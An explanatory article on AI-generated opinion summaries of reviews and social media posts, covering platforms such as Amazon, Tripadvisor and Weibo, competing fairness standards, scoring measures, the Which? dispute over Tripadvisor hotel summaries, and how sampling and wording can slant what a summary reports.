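# Selective opinion summaries as a way of influencing public opinion

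## What opinion summaries are and why they could be misused

An opinion summary is a short text, or a set of counts, that reports what many people have said about one subject, such as a kettle, a hotel or a government policy. The opinions come from reviews, social media posts or comments. Computer scientists call the task opinion summarisation. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, describe its aim as shortening the text while keeping the core message and the opinions in it. Since 2023, online shops, travel sites and social networks have shown the public such summaries written by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

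Opinion summaries are useful because there are often too many reviews to read. Amazon counted nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings from 125 million customers in one year. *OpinioRAG* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2025) collected reviews of 500 hotels, with an average of about 1,500 per hotel, and notes that shoppers often skim fewer than ten before deciding. A summary gives readers some access to the opinions they would not have read, but it also makes them dependent on whoever produced it.

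Suppose that 200 people have reviewed an electric kettle. Of these reviewers, 120 praise how quickly it boils, 70 report that the lid broke within a few months, and 25 like the colour (some make more than one point). One summary might read, "Customers love how quickly this kettle boils and like its colour. Some mention problems with the lid." Another might read, "Many customers report that the lid broke within months, though the kettle boils quickly." Neither summary contains a false sentence, but a shopper could easily buy the kettle after reading the first and decide against it after reading the second.

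The 200 reviews are the input pool, which is everything the summary is presented as representing. An opinion's prevalence is the share of reviews in the pool that express it. For the broken lid this is 35 per cent, a figure that appears in neither text. The summariser is the whole system that turns the pool into a summary, including its selection steps, instructions and language model. The operator is the company or body that runs the summariser. A summary is slanted if it systematically favours some opinions over others relative to a stated standard of fairness, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a summariser's output would be slanted if it regularly produced the gentler kind of text for one brand and the harsher kind for its rivals.

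Real summaries are as vague about quantities as the invented ones. Digital Trends reproduced an early Amazon summary for an air purifier, in which "many customers" praised its effect on air quality while "some customers" had mixed opinions about how well it helped with allergies and asthma. The reader has to guess how many customers "many" means.

### Where readers meet them

Amazon began showing its review summaries to some mobile shoppers in the United States in August 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. They now appear under the words "Customers say", and Amazon's guide to the feature lists six countries, including Britain and India. Tripadvisor added hotel summaries in October 2023, according to Hospitality Today's *Tripadvisor launches AI-powered hotel review summaries* (2023). Apple released App Store review summaries to the general public in March 2025, AppleInsider reported. The travel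 trade outlet PhocusWire describes similar features at Google Maps, Booking.com and GetYourGuide.

Reddit launched Reddit Reviews in the United States on 10 November 2026 with about 10,000 products. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*, quotes the company's assurance that businesses cannot pay to have products featured. The source material differs from Amazon's. Scire (2026), in *Reddit launches crowdsourced Reddit Reviews*, relays The Verge's description of a system that gathers threads and comments from many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) into one product page. People who were talking to one another therefore end up as reviewers. The page has a section headed "what people are saying" and a chart of how many comments are positive, negative or mixed, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Reddit Is Turning User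 Conversations Into AI-Powered Product Reviews* (2026).

Opinion summaries are most commonly used in shopping, but operators have also applied them to discussion of news and public affairs. Weibo, a leading Chinese social media platform, launched AI summaries of trending hashtags in 2024. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies these summaries. Roth's *Meta's AI is summarizing some bizarre Facebook comment sections* describes Meta's AI summarising comment sections in the Facebook app, also in 2024. According to The Keyword's *Meta's AI comment summaries*, these summaries appear at the top of the comments. It gives the example "Most users like the movie's plot but criticize its ending." A reader could check this claim about a majority only by going through the comments.

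Discourse, a package for running online forums, also offers AI summaries of discussions, and threads about them were active on its support site as late as September 2026. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that groups similar comments so that the people who manage a channel can review, answer or delete them together. It sorts opinions but doesn't summarise them for the audience. The Green Party of Canada has asked the developers of Decidim, a platform on which citizens debate proposals, to add AI summaries between a proposal and its comments. Its request, *AI-generated summaries of long comment chains*, points out that a busy site can collect over a hundred comments on one proposal, which is unfair to people without time to read them. The request doesn't show that Decidim has built the feature, but the same reason would apply to almost any public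 consultation.

### How a summariser works

Summarisers use two basic methods. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the input. LexRank, one of the older programs that Huang and colleagues tested, links sentences with similar wording and picks those with the most links. For the kettle it would probably choose a sentence about fast boiling, since many others resemble it. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, as a language model does when someone asks it to sum up a page of comments.

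According to Nayeem and Rafiei, extraction keeps to what people wrote but often reads as disjointed, whereas abstraction reads smoothly but risks hallucination, meaning statements that the input does not support. The main way to slant an extractive summary is through the choice and order of the copied sentences. A model that writes its own text can also slant a summary through wording, for example by using "some" where "many" would be accurate, or "problems with the lid" where customers wrote that the lid broke.

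Current products often combine the two methods in a series of steps. The order varies, and some systems merge steps, but most require the same decisions to turn reviews into a finished page.

The operator first decides which reviews to include. Amazon uses only written reviews from verified purchases, so star ratings without text don't count toward the summary. Booking.com accepts reviews only from people who completed a stay booked through its site, while Tripadvisor asks for no proof of a stay, according to PhocusWire. Apple says that for its App Store summaries, it removes spam, profanity and fraudulent reviews before a language model processes the rest.

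Next comes a choice of subset, because a summariser may use much less than the whole pool. Tripadvisor works from the past twelve months of reviews and Booking.com from the past three years. On Weibo, Liu and Zhang found, the summary of a hashtag rests on a sample of the posts. Other systems select by relevance. In Nayeem and Rafiei's design, a program called a retriever takes a query such as "fitness facilities", ranks the sentences in the reviews by how well they match it, and passes on only the best matches:

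S = Top-K(R(Q, D))

Here D is the full set of review sentences, Q the query, R the ranking function and K the number of sentences kept. The language model receives only S from the reviews, so a sentence ranked K + 1 has no effect on the generated text, however many people would have agreed with it.

The summariser must also sort opinions into themes, which Apple and Tripadvisor do quite differently. Apple's system breaks each review into single points, each with one topic and one sentiment, then groups the points and favours popular topics, with some weight for balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It gives low priority to matters outside the app itself, such as food quality in a review of a delivery app. Tripadvisor fixed its themes in advance. *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* (Varuni G. and Raja H., 2024) explains that the company took the list, which includes cleanliness, value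 and location, from a survey of 6,000 users. A fixed list makes hotels easy to compare, but presumably makes a complaint that fits none of the themes less likely to reach the summary.

A program judges sentiment by labelling each opinion as positive, negative or neutral. One common format is a triplet of aspect, opinion and sentiment, so that "the bathroom was clean" becomes (bathroom, clean, +1). Amazon summarises such labels for shoppers by putting a green tick beside a product feature when most of the comments on it are positive and an orange minus sign when most are negative. A feature that 55 per cent of commenters like therefore gets the same tick as one that 95 per cent like, although shoppers can click on the feature to see the counts.

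A language model writes the text only at this point. Apple limits its summaries to between 100 and 300 characters. It trained its model first on summaries by human experts, then on drafts that people had corrected. Tripadvisor gives GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, the selected quotations and detailed style instructions. Its engineers write that they took great care to keep the result neutral. The page also carries a one-word verdict on each theme, such as "Immaculate" for cleanliness, which leaves no room for dissenting guests' opinions.

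Last, the operator decides where the summary goes. Amazon puts its paragraph at the top of the customer reviews. On Weibo in December 2024, a reader had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded box and click again to see the full summary on a new page. Many operators link the summary to the underlying reviews or comments, but following the link takes up some of the time that the summary was meant to save.

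A dispute over Tripadvisor shows how these ordinary design choices can matter. The British consumer organisation Which? (2026) found that the AI summary at the top of Tripadvisor's page for the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a hotel in Cape Verde, described its cleanliness as "spotless". When Which? checked in March 2026, reviews of the same hotel contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. Google's summary of the hotel included a warning of possible illness. Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation, pointed out that readers can click through to the reviews, and said that its summaries treat reviews equally whatever their rating and highlight what reviewers mention most often. Which? gave no total number of reviews, so the prevalence of the complaint is unknown, and it did not accuse Tripadvisor of setting out to flatter the hotel. A rule that favours the most frequent themes can leave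 out a serious complaint from a minority of guests even if nobody intends it to.

### From bias to misuse

The concern that someone might produce such an effect on purpose goes back at least to Huang and colleagues. In the introduction to their 2023 paper, they observed that companies can use these models on product reviews and social media posts, and that biased ones could become "a tool to influence and manipulate people's opinions". They gave this as a reason for studying fairness, which they measured by running eight summarisers on 178 clusters of tweets about COVID-19 and checking how well the summaries preserved the range of stances in the tweets. They did not try to slant the summaries or test whether the summaries changed readers' views. Liu and Zhang restated the worry about social media in 2026, writing that a language model that "retells" a public discussion to a large audience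 may affect how people see the issue.

A biased summariser, then, is not yet a misused one. Misuse requires somebody who wants a particular slant, and it succeeds only if readers respond. Neither paper sets out the steps in between, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. An opinion summary can favour some opinions over others without saying anything false.
2. Someone has the means and a motive to make it do so.
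3. Readers take the summary as a picture of what most people think.
4. That belief changes their opinions or choices.
5. Readers do not notice the slant, or do not correct for it.

The conclusion is that someone could use opinion summaries to shift what people think or do without publishing a single false sentence.

Suppose a shop earns more from the kettle than from competing models, and instructs its summariser to lead with strengths and keep faults brief. A shopper reads that "some" customers mention the lid and infers that nearly everyone is satisfied. This is the shopper's perceived majority, meaning what a reader believes most people think, which may differ from what they do think. The shopper buys the kettle and never scrolls down to the 70 complaints. A summary of opinions on a proposed law could mislead a voter in the same way, though people may well be readier to follow a crowd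 in buying a kettle than in judging a law.

The argument needs all five premises, but if some of them fail, a different problem can remain. If nobody has a motive to slant a summary, careless design may still accidentally give readers a false idea of majority opinion. If readers form no view about the majority, a summary might still sway them by including some reasons and leaving out others. For example, a shopper who never learns that the lid breaks misses a good reason not to buy, whatever most customers think.

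## What counts as a fair summary of many opinions

Every summary leaves something out, so omitting an opinion does not by itself make a summary slanted. Anyone who calls a summary slanted is comparing it with the one they think a fair summariser would have written. People can disagree about what that fair summary would include even when they agree on every fact about the opinions being summarised.

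Suppose a hotel has 100 reviews, each making only one point. In 70 of them guests praise the comfort of the rooms, in 20 they complain about noise, and in 10 they report falling ill after eating at the hotel. The summary has room for three sentences. There are at least four standards for choosing what those sentences cover, and they lead to different summaries.

### Four standards

One standard gives each opinion space in proportion to how many people hold it. If 70% of guests comment on comfort, 20% on noise and 10% on falling ill, a three-sentence summary should give comfort 2.1 sentences, noise 0.6 and illness 0.3. The summariser has to round these to whole sentences. If the summariser gives comfort its two full sentences and the last one to the opinion with the largest remaining fraction, noise gets one sentence and illness gets none. The reader then never learns that one guest in ten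 reported falling ill. With this way of rounding, illness is guaranteed a sentence only if the summary has at least six.

Choosing statements for a summary is similar to allocating seats in a parliament by proportional representation, and some researchers have studied it with tools from voting theory. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats contributors as voters and the statements chosen for a summary as winning candidates. It then calculates a notional budget for each voter, which is higher for people whose views the summary represents well. Under one method, the average budget was 0.27 and 0.29 for the two over-represented topics but 0.12 for infrastructure and transit, which the summary had neglected.

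Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call the proportional standard ratio fairness. They count a summary as unfair only if any group's share of the summary falls below a set fraction of its share of the source. They suggest a fraction of 0.8 or more for political opinions and less for product reviews. At 0.8, comfort would need at least 56 per cent of the hotel summary, noise 16 per cent and illness 8 per cent. No set of three equally long sentences can meet all three conditions. But Zhang and colleagues count words, not sentences, so a summariser could pass by writing at length about comfort and adding that "a few fell ill". They also say the fraction can be zero where each opinion only needs to appear, but their formula would then pass a summary that left an opinion out, since no share can be below zero.

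Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object to dividing a summary's space in proportion to the number of positive and negative reviews, because reviewers repeat one another. In their example, 67 per cent of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33 per cent are negative and spread evenly over four. A proportional summary would have to make one of the positive points twice. They add that a language model can use words like "most" or "a few" to show how common an opinion is in a single sentence.

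This objection favours equal coverage, which gives every distinct opinion the same space however many people hold it. The hotel summary would have one sentence each on comfort, noise and illness. If the sentences begin "Most guests", "Some guests" and "A few guests", the reader also gets a rough idea of the proportions. Without those words, the three opinions seem equally common. Equal coverage also depends on how the summariser divides up the opinions. If soft beds, large rooms and good heating count as three opinions instead of one, praise for comfort gets three sentences out of five, even though the guests' views are the same.

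Much of the early research focused on who wrote the opinions. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, argued that a summary should treat social groups fairly, such as men and women or supporters of rival parties. They found that the groups in their data wrote tweets of similar quality but expressed different opinions, so under-representing a group would suppress its opinions. One of their datasets was about the allergy drug Claritin. An earlier analysis of those tweets had found that women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not.

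Dash and colleagues describe three versions of group fairness. Equal representation gives each group the same number of tweets in the summary. Proportional representation gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the input. The third version, "no adverse impact", adapts a rule that an American government agency uses to check for bias in hiring. Each group's selection rate, the share of its tweets that the summariser selects, must be at least 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. The Claritin data contained 2,505 tweets by women and 1,532 by men. A summary with 33 tweets by women and 17 by men passes this test, because the men's selection rate is 84 per cent of the women's. Replacing one man's tweet with a woman's lowers the figure to 77 per cent, and the summary fails. A summary with 31 tweets by women and 19 by men is almost exactly proportional but does not give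 equal representation. Dash and colleagues do not recommend any one version over the others, and say that different applications may need different ones.

Group fairness does little to ensure that a summary of the hotel's reviews mentions the guests who fell ill. Suppose that 60 of the reviewers were couples and 40 were families, and that all ten reports of illness came from families. The most proportional three-sentence summary would take two sentences from couples and one from a family, but the family's sentence could still be about the comfortable beds. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) later observed in *Fairness for Whom?* that such work had considered fairness to writers and neglected readers, whose own judgements turned out to depend on the context. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how some researchers have since turned from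 representing groups to covering opinions.

Under the remaining standard, a summary gives priority to the opinions that matter most to the reader's decision. Someone choosing a hotel probably cares more about avoiding food poisoning than about having a soft bed. A summariser could multiply each opinion's prevalence by a weight for its importance. With weights of 1 for comfort, 2 for noise and 20 for illness, the scores are 70, 40 and 200, so illness comes first. It would stay first with any weight above 7. These numbers are invented, and in practice somebody would have to choose the weights. A light sleeper might want noise to come before comfort. Ranking by severity also gives prominence to reports that may be mistaken or false, which would harm a hotel if three people had wrongly blamed its kitchen for a virus.

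### Scoring coverage and prevalence

Researchers need scores to compare thousands of summaries, and each score has a standard built into it. Huang and colleagues scored opinion diversity in their study of tweets about COVID-19. A classifier labelled every tweet as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a target, such as stay-at-home orders, and then labelled every sentence of the summary in the same way. They removed duplicates, which left one set of stances for the tweets and another for the summary. Precision, P, is the share of the summary's stances that also occur in the tweets. Recall, R, is the share of the tweets' stances that also occur in the summary. The diversity score is the F1 score, which combines the two:

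F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one example from Huang and colleagues, the tweets included supportive, opposing and neutral stances. ChatGPT's summary included only support and opposition, so its precision was 1, its recall 2/3 and its score 0.8. A summary by an older model, Pegasus, included only the neutral stance and scored 0.5. The classifiers used to label stances were right about 82 per cent of the time on test data. For tweets about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, they had to use a classifier trained on opinions about Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist.

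A more basic problem is that a set records only whether a stance is present. Suppose 95 per cent of tweets support a policy and 5 per cent oppose it. A summary with one sentence for each side has a precision and recall of 1, and therefore a perfect diversity score, but a reader could easily conclude that the public is evenly split. A summary that reported only the 95 per cent view would score 0.67, so a developer who chose between the two by score would pick the one that suggests an even split. A later section describes an experiment on whether this kind of false balance misleads people.

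Huang and colleagues measured diversity "rather than quantity" because they thought a summary should include diverse opinions however many people hold them. They charted the share of each stance separately. They also measured how similar each summary was to its tweets, using a language model's numerical representations of the text. For face masks, the summaries produced by a program called Hybrid-TFIDF had the highest similarity, 0.90, but a diversity score of only 0.37. A summary can evidently resemble the average tweet closely and still leave out whole stances.

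Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposed a score that does depend on numbers. For a summary of n sentences and a pool of m reviews, it is:

Prevalence score = (1 / mn) × Σₖ tₖ rₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ)

C is 1 if review xᵢ implies summary sentence yₖ, and 0 otherwise. The factor rₖ is 0 if an earlier sentence makes the same point, so a summariser cannot raise its score by repetition. The factor tₖ is 0 if the sentence is trivial, such as "It is a shoe" in a summary of shoe reviews. Each factor is otherwise 1. The score is the average share of reviews that support a sentence, with no credit for repeated or trivial sentences.

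On Malon's score, a summary that gives one sentence to each side of a 95–5 split scores 0.50, while one that reports only the majority scores 0.95. The measure therefore penalises false balance but also rewards leaving out the minority.

Li and colleagues propose a third measure, Equal Coverage. They sort the reviews into groups, usually by sentiment, and for each group estimate the probability that a random summary sentence reflects a random review from that group. The score is the average gap between these probabilities and the probability for all reviews together, so 0 is perfectly fair. Like Malon, they discount repeated points.

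The table shows how possible summaries of the hotel reviews would rate on the three measures if the software identified every opinion correctly. For Li and colleagues' measure, the groups are the three opinions.

| Sentences in the summary | Diversity score (higher is better) | Prevalence score (higher is better) | Coverage gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, comfort again, noise | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
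| Comfort, noise, illness | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Comfort, noise | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Comfort only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Illness only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The diversity score is the same whether a summary mentions only comfort or only illness, although seven times as many guests mentioned comfort. The coverage gap is smaller for the summary that mentions only illness, because a summary about comfort raises the average for all reviews and leaves the two neglected groups further below it. The prevalence score rises from 0.33 to 0.45 when the summariser deletes the sentence on illness, and to 0.70 when it also deletes the one on noise. None of the three measures depends on sentence order, so a summariser could put illness first or last without changing them.

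Malon acknowledges that a summariser aimed at prevalent opinions may overlook rare dangers, such as a product catching fire, and suggests searching the reviews for such risks separately. Human writers don't seem to follow the prevalence standard closely. On Amazon products with eight reviews each, three sets of human summaries scored between 0.22 and 0.24, only slightly above sentences picked at random, which scored 0.18 to 0.19. A program that picked the best-supported sentences scored 0.47. Malon attributes this to people's difficulty in remembering and counting opinions, though some writers may also have included a point because it seemed useful.

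Researchers who ask people which summary is fairer often tell them which standard to use. *Less Is More?* (2025) asked judges to choose the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions best matched the reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) asked judges to choose the fairer summary according to whether it "equally covers negative and positive opinions". If most reviews of a product were positive, the same summary could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other. Such tests can show that an automatic score agrees with people who apply a given standard, but not that the standard is right.

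The choice of standard can also change which model looks fairest. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 language models on news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The two models that came closest to giving each side equal space, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B, strayed furthest from the proportions of the input. The study tested summaries of news, not of opinions, and some of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers measured the two standards. In 75 of the 181 news events, there was exactly one article from each side, so both standards required the same thing, but the researchers classified individual sentences to measure equality and whole summaries to measure proportionality. Even people who agree on a standard can get different results if they measure it differently.

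### The Tripadvisor dispute

These differences are central to the dispute between Which? and Tripadvisor. Euronews' *Tripadvisor AI review summaries are ‘potentially life-threatening’* (2026) reported the consumer organisation's findings on 3 July. Tripadvisor's summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria in Cape Verde called the cleanliness "spotless" and said the restaurants earned "rave reviews", but guests had written about raw chicken, and about flies and birds in the buffet food. Which? counted 32 one- and two-star reviews between December 2025 and April 2026, of which 14 reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill. At least 412 holidaymakers who say they became ill after staying there have joined a group legal action, and there have been seven reported deaths since 2023. The hotel's owner, RIU, replied that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene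 standards and are certified by outside consultants.

Pasola (2026), who wrote up the investigation for *Which? Travel*, notes that the 102 mentions of food poisoning do not necessarily represent 102 sick guests. If each mention did come from a separate review, they would make up 10 per cent of a pool of 1,000 reviews but only 2 per cent of a pool of 5,000. The 412 people in the legal action are a reason to take the complaints seriously, but their number does not measure prevalence, since Which? does not report how many of them wrote reviews.

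Google's warning about the same hotel mentioned birds in the buffet areas and outbreaks of illness. For the Britannia International hotel in London, Google highlighted guests' complaints of "filthy" conditions, while Tripadvisor reported that guests often praised the clean rooms. Google also said Britannia was often rated among the UK's worst hotel chains. This seems to come from surveys or news reports, so the two companies may have been summarising different material. The comparison shows that a warning was possible, but not that Google would have produced one from Tripadvisor's reviews.

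Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation. It described its summaries as snapshots of a large volume of reviews, not meant to replace them, and argued that readers need not trust the AI blindly because they can click through to the reviews. The company said that it had not hidden any reviews, that it continuously monitors and refines its models, and that its users have the common sense to check AI advice. It said the suggestion that travellers were in danger was unfounded and appeared designed to generate controversy.

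Tripadvisor said its system treats reviews equally and highlights the most frequent points, without deliberately giving extra weight to older or more positive reviews or suppressing particular comments. It accepted that serious but fairly rare problems may therefore not emerge as a main theme, even though they clearly matter to the people who experienced them. Its systems automatically suppress the whole AI summary for any hotel whose reviews contain warnings about serious safety incidents, such as death, drugging or sexual assault, to keep those warnings highly visible.

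Tripadvisor's reply draws on three different standards. Highlighting what guests mention most often is a prevalence standard, and the Riu Palace summary may well meet it. But Tripadvisor also told Which? that it wants its summaries to show the full range of praise and criticism "without favouring one sentiment or the other". That standard is close to equal coverage, and a summary that doesn't mention illness is hard to defend under it. The safeguard fits the third standard, which is based on the reader's decision, because even a rare report of a death can matter more to that decision than any amount of praise.

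It is unclear whether the safeguard failed at the Riu Palace. Which? says that one guest died in 2026 but does not say whether any review on the page reported the death, and Tripadvisor's examples of a serious incident do not include food poisoning. Suppressing the summary removes misleading praise, but it also gives readers no warning, so they have to find the reports among the other reviews.

Even the prevalence standard does not clearly justify the word "spotless", because the result depends on which reviews are counted. Suppose only 25 of the 100 reviews in the hotel example mention hygiene, including the 10 that report illness. Illness then appears in 10 per cent of all reviews but 40 per cent of those that mention hygiene. The second figure seems the fairer basis for a one-word verdict on cleanliness, because such a verdict appears to summarise the reviews about hygiene.

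Treating every review equally can also make a summary misleading. Tay (2019), in *Not All Reviews Are Equal*, points out that some reviewers are habitually lenient and others harsh, and that some care more about certain topics. An operator could adjust for these differences, but it would then have to decide whose reviews to discount, and critics could easily accuse it of bias.

A summary can technically include an opinion while conveying almost nothing about it. At Kaia Coracesium in Turkey, another hotel that Which? examined, several guests reported repeated sexual harassment by male staff. Tripadvisor's summary called the service "friendly" and mentioned "lapses" noted by a few. If "lapses" refers to the harassment, the summary covers the complaint and roughly indicates how common it was, but leaves out how serious it was.

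### What an accusation of misuse has to show

An operator accused of slanting a summary can usually find a standard under which the summary is fair. If the hotel's owner complains that the summary mentions illness first, the operator can reply that safety matters most to guests. If a sick guest complains that the summary omits illness, the operator can reply that 90 per cent of reviewers did not mention it. Both replies are reasonable, so a single summary is weak evidence of misuse unless the operator had already said which standard it follows.

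A series of summaries can be much better evidence than a single one. Suppose a booking site earns more from one hotel than from its rival, and both have the same 70, 20 and 10 reviews. For the more profitable hotel, the site writes two sentences on comfort and one on noise. For the rival, it puts illness first. Each summary is defensible by itself, but the site cannot easily defend using different standards for the two hotels.

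Coverage Parity, a measure that Li and colleagues proposed for whole collections of summaries, can miss this. For each group of reviews, such as the positive ones, it averages how far the summaries over-represent or under-represent them. A summariser that regularly favours positive reviews scores badly, but one that errs equally often in both directions scores well. If the booking site exaggerates praise for its partner and complaints about the rival to the same degree, the errors cancel out and the site appears fair. An investigator would have to calculate the averages separately for each hotel, and would need some idea beforehand of which hotels the site had a reason to favour.

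## How selection changes the opinions a summary reports

Every standard in the previous section compares a summary with its input pool, but the language model that writes the summary often receives only part of that pool. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) attributes this to the limit on how much text a model can process at once and the higher cost of processing longer inputs. A summary can therefore be faithful to everything the model received and still misreport the opinions in the full pool.

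Selection can favour an opinion through the choice of posts, the themes a system keeps, the order in which the model reads the posts, the opinions the summary omits, and words of quantity such as "some", "many" and "most".

### Which posts reach the model

Suppose 1,000 people post about a plan to close a city street to cars, 400 in favour and 600 against. A sampling program picks 20 per cent of the posts in favour and 10 per cent of the posts against, perhaps because it picks more often from accounts with many followers and the plan's supporters happen to have more followers. The sample then contains 80 posts in favour and 60 against, which makes it 57 per cent favourable. A model that reads those 140 posts and writes "Most people support the plan" has summarised its input accurately, but 60 per cent of the people who posted oppose the plan.

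More generally, if a share p of the pool is favourable and each favourable post is w times as likely to enter the sample as an unfavourable one, the favourable share of the sample is:

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

For the street, this is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57 per cent. The majority reverses once w exceeds (1 − p) / p. That threshold is 9 when 10 per cent of the pool is favourable, 1.5 when 40 per cent is, and 1.2 when 45 per cent is. A sampler with a mild preference can therefore reverse a close division of opinion. Reversing a lopsided one takes a much heavier weighting, which outsiders would presumably notice more easily.

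Small samples can also reverse a majority by chance. If a program draws nine posts at random from a large pool that is 40 per cent favourable, most of the nine will be favourable about 27 per cent of the time. If the program gives favourable posts double weight, the figure rises to 67 per cent. Across many topics, the random program is unreliable but not slanted because it makes mistakes in both directions, while the weighted program keeps making mistakes in the same direction.

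"Most people support the plan" is false of the 1,000 posts, even though the model wrote it in good faith. A summary limited to true sentences could read, "Many people support the plan, while some object to it." With 400 people in support and 600 opposed, that is literally true, but it still suggests that supporters outnumber opponents.

Careful sampling can make a summary fairer, so sampling alone is no reason for suspicion. *Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* notes that models tend to give majority views too much weight when the mix of inputs is uncontrolled, and proposes selecting a representative set of opinions before giving them to the model. Selection can protect a minority view, but it can also make that view seem more common than it is or remove it from the summary.

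### The Weibo study

Liu and Zhang measured the effects of selection on a working platform. From Weibo's list of top searches in November 2024, they collected 2,421 hashtags that had AI summaries. They also collected the 22,172 posts that the summaries drew on and all 644,485 posts published under those hashtags in the week around each one's last appearance on the list. The average summary used about nine of 266 posts.

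A language model scored the sentiment of every text, usually on a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive). Liu and Zhang could then separate the effect of choosing the posts from the effect of writing the summary.

| Text | Mean sentiment | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | – |
| Sampled posts | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| AI summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

Both steps made the result more positive, but the writing step accounts for about nine-tenths of the total shift. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.62, so its effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

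The evidence of positive bias in the sampling step is weaker. Liu and Zhang found a statistically significant difference between the sampled posts and all posts for 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags. However, their test compared all of a hashtag's posts with a single average from about nine sampled posts, and even a fair random sample of nine will often have an unusual average. The test also counted both positive and negative differences. The gap of 0.06 is better evidence of a positive slant, but it is small, and Liu and Zhang report no separate test for it.

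The large gap at the writing step also needs some caution, because the scoring model may simply rate the polished prose of summaries as more positive than short posts full of slang and emojis. Sentiment also differs from opinion. A cheerful post about a minister's resignation, for example, is positive in tone but hostile to the minister. The study therefore shows that the summaries sounded more positive than the discussion, but not how many of them reported the wrong majority.

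The summaries made the discussion sound more positive than it was, but another of the study's results suggests that most did not reverse its overall mood. Before the hashtags left the top-search list, posts under hashtags with positive summaries were on average 0.46 points more positive than posts under hashtags with no summary, and posts under hashtags with negative summaries were 1.12 points more negative.

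Liu and Zhang noticed that the sampled posts often came from influential users, such as verified institutions and accounts with large followings. They also pointed to the Chinese government's long-standing promotion of "positive energy" online, which may have shaped the model and the platform's rules. They did not investigate whether anyone at Weibo wanted the summaries to be positive.

Liu and Zhang then asked whether the summaries changed the tone of later posts. In late 2024 Weibo provided summaries for some hashtags and not others, which created a natural experiment. Using nearly a million posts, they compared 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that did not. They calculated how much each group's average sentiment changed after a hashtag's last day on the top-search list, then compared the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. If positive summaries make people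 post more positively, sentiment should rise more, or fall less, under the hashtags that have them.

Liu and Zhang found no significant effect. The estimate was −0.041 for positive summaries and 0.013 for negative ones. The standard errors imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly −0.12 to 0.04 and −0.10 to 0.13, which rule out a large change in tone but not a small one. The result held when they matched hashtags by type, popularity, length and time on the list, and when they excluded hashtags that had appeared on the list more than once.

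Perhaps few users read the summaries. The feature was then available only in the mobile app, though Weibo had added it to the website as a tab by May 2025. It became active for a hashtag only after enough users had asked for it, and reaching it took some scrolling and clicking. The experiment also measured what people posted, not what they believed, so it would have missed anyone who got a wrong idea of what most people think from a summary but never posted. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong effect of an inconspicuous summary on the tone of discussion, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a paragraph at the top of a page of reviews.

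### Which themes and opinions survive

After sampling, many systems sort opinions into themes and keep the most common ones. As with equal coverage, the result depends on how finely the system divides the opinions. Of the kettle's reviewers, 120 praised the fast boiling, 70 reported a broken lid and 25 liked the colour. A summary with room for two themes should mention speed and the lid. But if the system divides the lid complaints into a snapped hinge (20), a loose catch (18), a cracked rim (17) and a lid that no longer closes (15), the two most common themes are speed and colour. Every count is correct, but the summary omits the lid, which more than a third of reviewers complained about.

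Trying to cover a range of themes can also make a summary less likely to report the most common opinions. Malon tested a program called RecurSum, which tries to balance its sentences across topics. It scored 0.175 for prevalence, slightly worse than sentences picked at random. Malon suggests that balancing topics may conflict with reporting prevalent opinions. But CopyCat, which isn't designed to balance topics, got the same score, so this conflict can't be the whole explanation.

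*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest study of which opinions summaries leave out. It introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States. The researchers asked ten questions on public issues such as tariffs, refugees and tipping, each to a separate group of 300 people. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

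The researchers used these 4,500 judgements to train a smaller model to predict such ratings, then used it to test summaries by 18 language models. Its predictions are rough, with a correlation with the human ratings of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the best general-purpose language model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 18 models' overall average predicted scores were all between 0.55 and 0.62.

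In their first test of whether summaries represented minority opinions less well, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as the minority. The summaries represented this minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

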